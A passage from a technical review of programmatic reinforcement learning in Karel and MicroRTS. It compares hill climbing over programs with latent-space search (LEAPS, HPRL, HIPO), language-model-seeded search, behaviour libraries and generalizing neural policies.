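Beyond that, the explanation is close to a restatement, because HC with restarts is a series of independent climbs and its final score depends directly on how often a climb succeeds. Finding that climbs succeed more often in the programmatic space describes the advantage more precisely but doesn't show which feature of the space produces it. The latent space might contain fewer good programs, or surround them with worse ones. It might also waste samples, since a neighbourhood of 250 contains only 150 real alternatives if 40% of neighbours decode into the current program. Carvalho and colleagues don't report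 the share of neighbours that improve the return or the share of good programs in each space, either of which would help to separate these causes.

The starting distribution and the noise level could also matter. Swapping the starting programs hardly changed the final scores, so the starting distribution is probably a minor factor. The effect of the noise level is less certain, because Trivedi and colleagues chose that level for the cross-entropy method, and Carvalho and colleagues do not report convergence rates for HC at other noise levels on the same task.

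A fixed noise level also makes nearly all steps in the latent space about the same length, because random noise in 256 numbers averages out. Mutations of a syntax tree vary much more in size. This variation might help on DoorKey, where an occasional large change could supply the missing second stage. But latent steps of equal length can still produce very unequal changes in the decoded programs, so this is only a possibility.

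### Compression and ease of search

Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that the value of a latent space depends on two properties. One is how much it compresses the programmatic space, since compression leaves fewer programs to evaluate. The other is how conducive it is to search, meaning how well the returns of nearby candidates guide the search towards a good program. They take their results to suggest that current latent spaces lack one or both properties.

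The convergence rate is relevant to the second property, but they did not measure compression. Vector length can't replace that measurement, because HPRL's vectors are shorter than LEAPS's but can still decode into an enormous number of programs. The only latent space they measured was LEAPS's, so for HPRL the conjecture rests on its scores in the ten tasks.

In the thesis, Carvalho goes further, expecting that languages more expressive than Karel's will still need a latent representation. Carvalho hypothesizes that a high convergence rate requires compression. Combined with high behaviour similarity, compression could give each candidate a more varied set of neighbours, with fewer repeating the same behaviour. But a compressed space may leave out the programs a task needs.

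Earlier research on other kinds of program synthesis had mixed results. According to Carvalho, David Lynch, James McDermott and Michael O'Neill found in 2020 that evolutionary search in a latent space was competitive with search over programs, but that search over programs succeeded more often on problems with discontinuous scores. In the same year, Paweł Liskowski and colleagues found that searching the latent space worked better than genetic programming, which evolves programs by editing them. In both cases, the task specification describes the desired solution, for instance through examples of inputs and outputs. Carvalho suggests that a searchable space is easier to learn for such tasks than for reinforcement learning.

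A later system fits that suggestion. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to learn its own small programming language and execute programs in it. Execution is differentiable, unlike in Karel, so gradient descent can improve a program directly. The network learned to shift sequences by one to five places. On shifts of six to ten places, its first guesses were never correct, but gradient search raised the accuracy to 99%. The search could check its answers against input-output examples, whereas a search in Karel receives only a return.

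## What later experiments did with the finding

Carvalho and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, on 8 May 2024. Shao-Hua Sun of National Taiwan University, a co-author of LEAPS and HPRL, built on it that year with Max Liu (not the Liu who led the work on HPRL), Chan-Hung Yu and others. They describe HC as the state of the art in Karel, and their method, LLM-GS (large language model-guided search), runs HC over programs instead of searching a latent space.

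### Hill climbing from programs written by GPT-4

They object that HC takes tens of millions of program runs, which rules it out wherever each run is slow or expensive. The figure is right as an upper limit, since they allowed one million evaluations and ran each program on 32 starting grids, for a total of 32 million runs. Many tasks need far fewer, and in their own appendix they estimate that HC needs thousands to millions of programs. They make the same objection to LEAPS and HPRL, so it gives no reason to prefer a latent space.

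LLM-GS reduces the amount of search needed by starting from better programs. The user describes the task in plain English, and GPT-4 writes programs for it. GPT-4's training data contained far more Python than Karel code, so Liu and colleagues had it write a restricted form of Python, which a converter translates into Karel. On DoorKey, about 95% of the resulting programs could run, compared with 76% when GPT-4 wrote Karel code directly. The programs were rarely good enough to use unchanged. The best program in each batch scored an average of 0.63 on DoorKey, 0.29 on CleanHouse and 0.09 on Snake.

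The search then starts a climb from each program in turn, beginning with the one that has the highest return. The number of neighbours per round, $k$, grows with the number of programs evaluated so far, $n$:

$$k(n)=2^{\,5+6r(n)}, \qquad r(n)=\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{2\log n}{\log N}-1\right)\right)\right]$$

where $N$ is the budget of one million. This gives 32 neighbours at the start, 256 after 1,000 programs, about 724 after 10,000 and 2,048 at the end. The idea is that a good starting program may need only a small repair, so the search shouldn't spend much on each one early on. The narrow phase is short, though. After 1% of the budget, the search already samples more than 700 neighbours a round. Liu and colleagues tried eight versions of the schedule on DoorKey and CleanHouse and found no significant differences.

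On DoorKey, LLM-GS converged within about 500,000 evaluations, which is still 16 million program runs, while HC and the latent searches had not converged after a million evaluations. GPT-4's starting programs help because they reflect the task's two stages. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, one loop looks for the key and another looks for the goal, but both navigate badly. HC can improve the navigation step by step, but if it starts from a random program, it has to find a working second stage in a single mutation. The GPT-4 version dates from April 2024 and newer models have long replaced it, so these scores don't show what a language model can write now.

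The most useful experiment for comparing the search spaces is one by Liu and colleagues, who started searches in both spaces from GPT-4's programs. On DoorKey and CleanHouse, they ran the cross-entropy method, CEBS and two forms of HC in the latent space, and four forms of HC in the programmatic space. HC in the programmatic space still performed best with these starting programs, which already contained useful structure, unlike the random starting points that Carvalho and colleagues had swapped between the spaces.

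However, the starting points may not have stayed equal. A latent search must encode a program as a vector before using it, and decoding that vector can lose parts of the program, as happened to the DoorKey program that fell from 0.9375 to −0.5. Some of the gap could therefore come from this loss rather than from worse neighbours in the latent space. Either would be a practical disadvantage of searching there.

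This is also not a fully independent replication. For LEAPS, Liu and colleagues used the original trained network but took the search code from Carvalho and colleagues, whose version omits the gradual noise reduction that the original search could apply. Liu and colleagues removed one mismatch in the earlier comparison by counting HPRL's results only up to the same limit of one million programs.

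### Latent search for longer tasks

Sun's group kept working on latent spaces. In *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (2024), Lin, Lee and colleagues, including Sun, train their space in the same way as LEAPS and on the same programs. Their method, HIPO, looks for several programs instead of one. A neural network, the controller, then receives the state of the grid and the last program used, and picks the next program to run. In reinforcement learning, a routine that a controller can call in this way is known as an option.

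HIPO finds the options with the cross-entropy method but changes how candidates are scored in two ways. It lowers the score of a vector that points in nearly the same direction as one already chosen, which encourages variety. This penalty is easy to compute because the programs are represented as vectors, whereas programs in text form have no ready-made measure of distance. HIPO also runs each candidate in random sequences with the earlier options, so that programs that work well with the others score higher.

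Lin and colleagues designed five Karel tasks that take more than 3,000 steps to finish and included HC as a baseline. The table gives the average return over five runs.

| Task | HIPO | HC | HPRL | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Farmer | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

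HC beats LEAPS and HPRL on all five tasks, so the 2024 result extends to tasks that Carvalho and colleagues never tried. HIPO beats HC on four of them, but this doesn't show that its space is easier to search, because HIPO also has three or five programs and a controller that receives the whole grid. HC has to solve the whole task with one short program that perceives only the robot's surroundings. When Lin and colleagues kept the controller but chose the options by plain cross-entropy search, returns fell below HC's on every task except Up-N-Down. They did not test a controller with options from HC, which would have shown whether HIPO's advantage comes from its space or from its controller and additional programs.

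Lin and colleagues compare HIPO with LEAPS and HPRL on the ten older tasks but leave HC out of the table. Compared with the HC scores that Carvalho and colleagues reported, HIPO's scores are higher on DoorKey (1.00 against 0.84) but lower on OneStroke (0.62 against 0.95), Snake (0.36 against 0.65) and, narrowly, Seeder.

*Program Machine Policy* described nearly the same three-stage method in November 2023, six months before the ICLR conference, so the choice of a latent space was also not a response to the finding.

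### Neighbours that behave differently

One weakness of the programmatic space is that some edits change a program's text but not its behaviour. Moraes and Lelis measured how common these edits are in MicroRTS, a game where two players gather resources, train units and fight. They generated 50 programs, made 1,000 edited versions ("neighbours") of each, and played them on three maps. On average, 19% of the neighbours behaved exactly like the original, though the share varied widely between programs.

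Their remedy is a library of programs that all behave differently, which they build as follows:

1. Run an ordinary local search on a training map and keep every program it tries.
2. Cut each program into the parts below each node of its syntax tree, and discard any part that cannot run by itself.
3. Record the action each remaining part chooses in 400 game states. This list of actions is the part's signature.
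4. Keep one part for each distinct signature.

The search makes a neighbour by replacing a branch of the current program with a library part of the same grammatical type. With these edits alone, only 1% of neighbours behaved like the original. In the actual searches, Moraes and Lelis made one neighbour in five by ordinary mutation, because the library may lack parts that a new map requires.

Moraes and Lelis then compared the two kinds of neighbourhood on six other maps, using hill climbing in both. For the same number of games played, the search with the library produced stronger policies on five maps and equally strong ones on the sixth, where a simple strategy already wins. Because the library had benefited from an earlier search on the training map, they added a baseline that started from the best program found in that search. The search with the library outperformed this baseline too.

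The resulting policies also played against the winners of the last three MicroRTS competitions. A draw counts as half a win in the winning rate.

| Opponent | Type | NoWhereToRun map | BloodBath map | Average of six maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAC | Written by people | 55.0% | 67.5% | 62.9% |
| Mayari | Written by people | 57.5% | 90.0% | 73.9% |
| RAISocketAI | Neural network | 40.8% | 100.0% | 83.1% |

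The two maps shown separately are the fairer test, since the opponents' developers had not prepared for the other four. The rates show that the policies are strong, but not how much the library contributed, because no policy from an ordinary programmatic search played the same opponents.

Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to Karel in *InnateCoder*, another paper with Lelis. They removed the need for a training task by asking the language model GPT-4o for 100 programs and cutting them into parts. They used the Crashable version of the tasks and took HC over programs as the state-of-the-art baseline. InnateCoder often needed far fewer episodes than HC to reach a given return, even though GPT-4o's own programs performed poorly.

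One of their control experiments is more informative about the search space. They filled the library with parts of random programs drawn from the grammar, without a language model, and this version could beat HC on DoorKey and Seeder. A likely reason is that the library holds each behaviour only once. Ordinary mutation often inserts a single action, but the library can hold only five of those, so most of its parts that can replace a statement are longer pieces such as loops. On DoorKey, one such piece could supply the missing second stage.

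In MicroRTS, a random library made the search worse than plain hill climbing. Moraes and colleagues think the result differed from Karel's because Trivedi and colleagues had set the probabilities in Karel's grammar by hand, so random programs there tend to contain useful parts. The results from both games suggest that learning about behaviour can improve a search when the learned material is good, which was also the hope behind LEAPS. But the library changes only which edits the search tries and leaves the candidates as programs, so nothing is lost in decoding.

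### Neural policies with the robot's view

Carvalho and colleagues gave better generalization as one reason to represent policies as programs. In Karel, the evidence came from Trivedi and colleagues, whose neural policies broke down when moved from small grids to 100×100 grids. Rajabpour and colleagues, a group that includes Lelis, suspected that the training set-up caused this. One of the older networks received the entire grid, which looks completely different when it grows. Another received only the robot's perceptions but used an LSTM, which has a learned memory and is harder to train.

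Rajabpour and colleagues trained a plain network without internal memory, giving it the robot's perceptions and last action. The last action lets the network distinguish the two moments in the staircase example that look identical to the robot, because one follows `move` and the other follows `turnRight`. They trained 30 such networks with PPO on each task and tested each on ten starting grids. In each table cell, the first number is the return on the small training grids and the second is the return on 100×100 grids. The lower three rows are earlier results from Trivedi and colleagues.

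| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, perceptions and last action | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |
| LSTM, perceptions | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.02 |
| Convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
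| LEAPS program | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.00 |

The plain network matches HC's perfect score on four tasks, and its score doesn't drop on the large grids. It fails on Harvester, probably because its last action alone is too little memory. A robot that sweeps the grid row by row has to turn left at one wall and right at the opposite one. Its perceptions and last action are the same when it reaches either wall, so the network must respond the same way at both. A program can respond differently because it has reached a different line of code at each wall.

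The claim that neural policies struggle in Karel is therefore too broad. It does not hold for these four tasks, and it is doubtful for some of the harder ones. Lin and colleagues report that a neural policy given the whole grid as input scored 0.96 on Seeder and 0.67 on Snake, where HC scored 1.00 and 0.65. The same kind of policy scored 0.48 on DoorKey and zero on CleanHouse. These results weaken the case that Karel tasks need programs, at least if the reason for using programs is generalization rather than readability. They do not affect the comparison between the two search spaces, which concerns how to find a program once someone has decided to use one.

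Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in the car-racing simulator that Verma and colleagues had used. Earlier networks drove fast on the training track and crashed on new ones. When Rajabpour and colleagues reduced the reward for speed, the networks drove more slowly, and most of those that learned the training tracks could also finish laps on unseen ones. However, only 13 of 30 networks learned the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 learned the harder one.

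They also proposed a task meant to favour programs, a maze with wide corridors in which the robot cannot simply follow a wall. A neural policy with memory scored about 0.1. FunSearch, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite Python code, produced breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. It scored 1.00 on mazes of both sizes. The comparison was uneven because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. It also needs a queue to store cells, which Karel's language cannot express because it has no variables.

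The same four authors developed the argument further in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. OOD stands for out of distribution, meaning situations unlike those in training. They argue that a representation generalizes under two conditions: it can express a policy that generalizes, and the search can find that policy. They conclude that programs and networks could both express good solutions to the older benchmarks, but that the networks had been trained in ways that made those solutions hard to find. The second condition is close to what Carvalho and colleagues measured with the convergence rate, since both concern whether the search can reach a good policy.

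### HC as a baseline

Not all later papers use HC as a baseline. LLM-GS and InnateCoder treat it as the method to outperform in Karel, and Lin and colleagues include it on their long tasks. Rajabpour and colleagues compare their networks with LEAPS and not with HC, although Lelis is a co-author. They were re-examining older claims about generalization that were based on LEAPS.

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* also leaves out HC. It presents a decision transformer, a network that builds a program one grammar rule at a time, trained on the 50,000 random programs that Trivedi and colleagues had generated. Its Karel experiments compare the decision transformer only with LEAPS, which the paper calls state of the art. The decision transformer matched or beat LEAPS on five of the six easier tasks and tried between 28 and 63 distinct programs per task, while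 LEAPS tried between 295 and about 30,000.

Including HC would have changed that comparison. On CleanHouse, the decision transformer scored 0.23 and LEAPS 0.16, while HC has a perfect score in the 2024 results. The decision transformer could still have the advantage of needing far fewer programs than HC, whose need for many programs Liu and colleagues saw as a weakness. The paper's main text cites nothing newer than 2023, so it may have been written before HC's results appeared.
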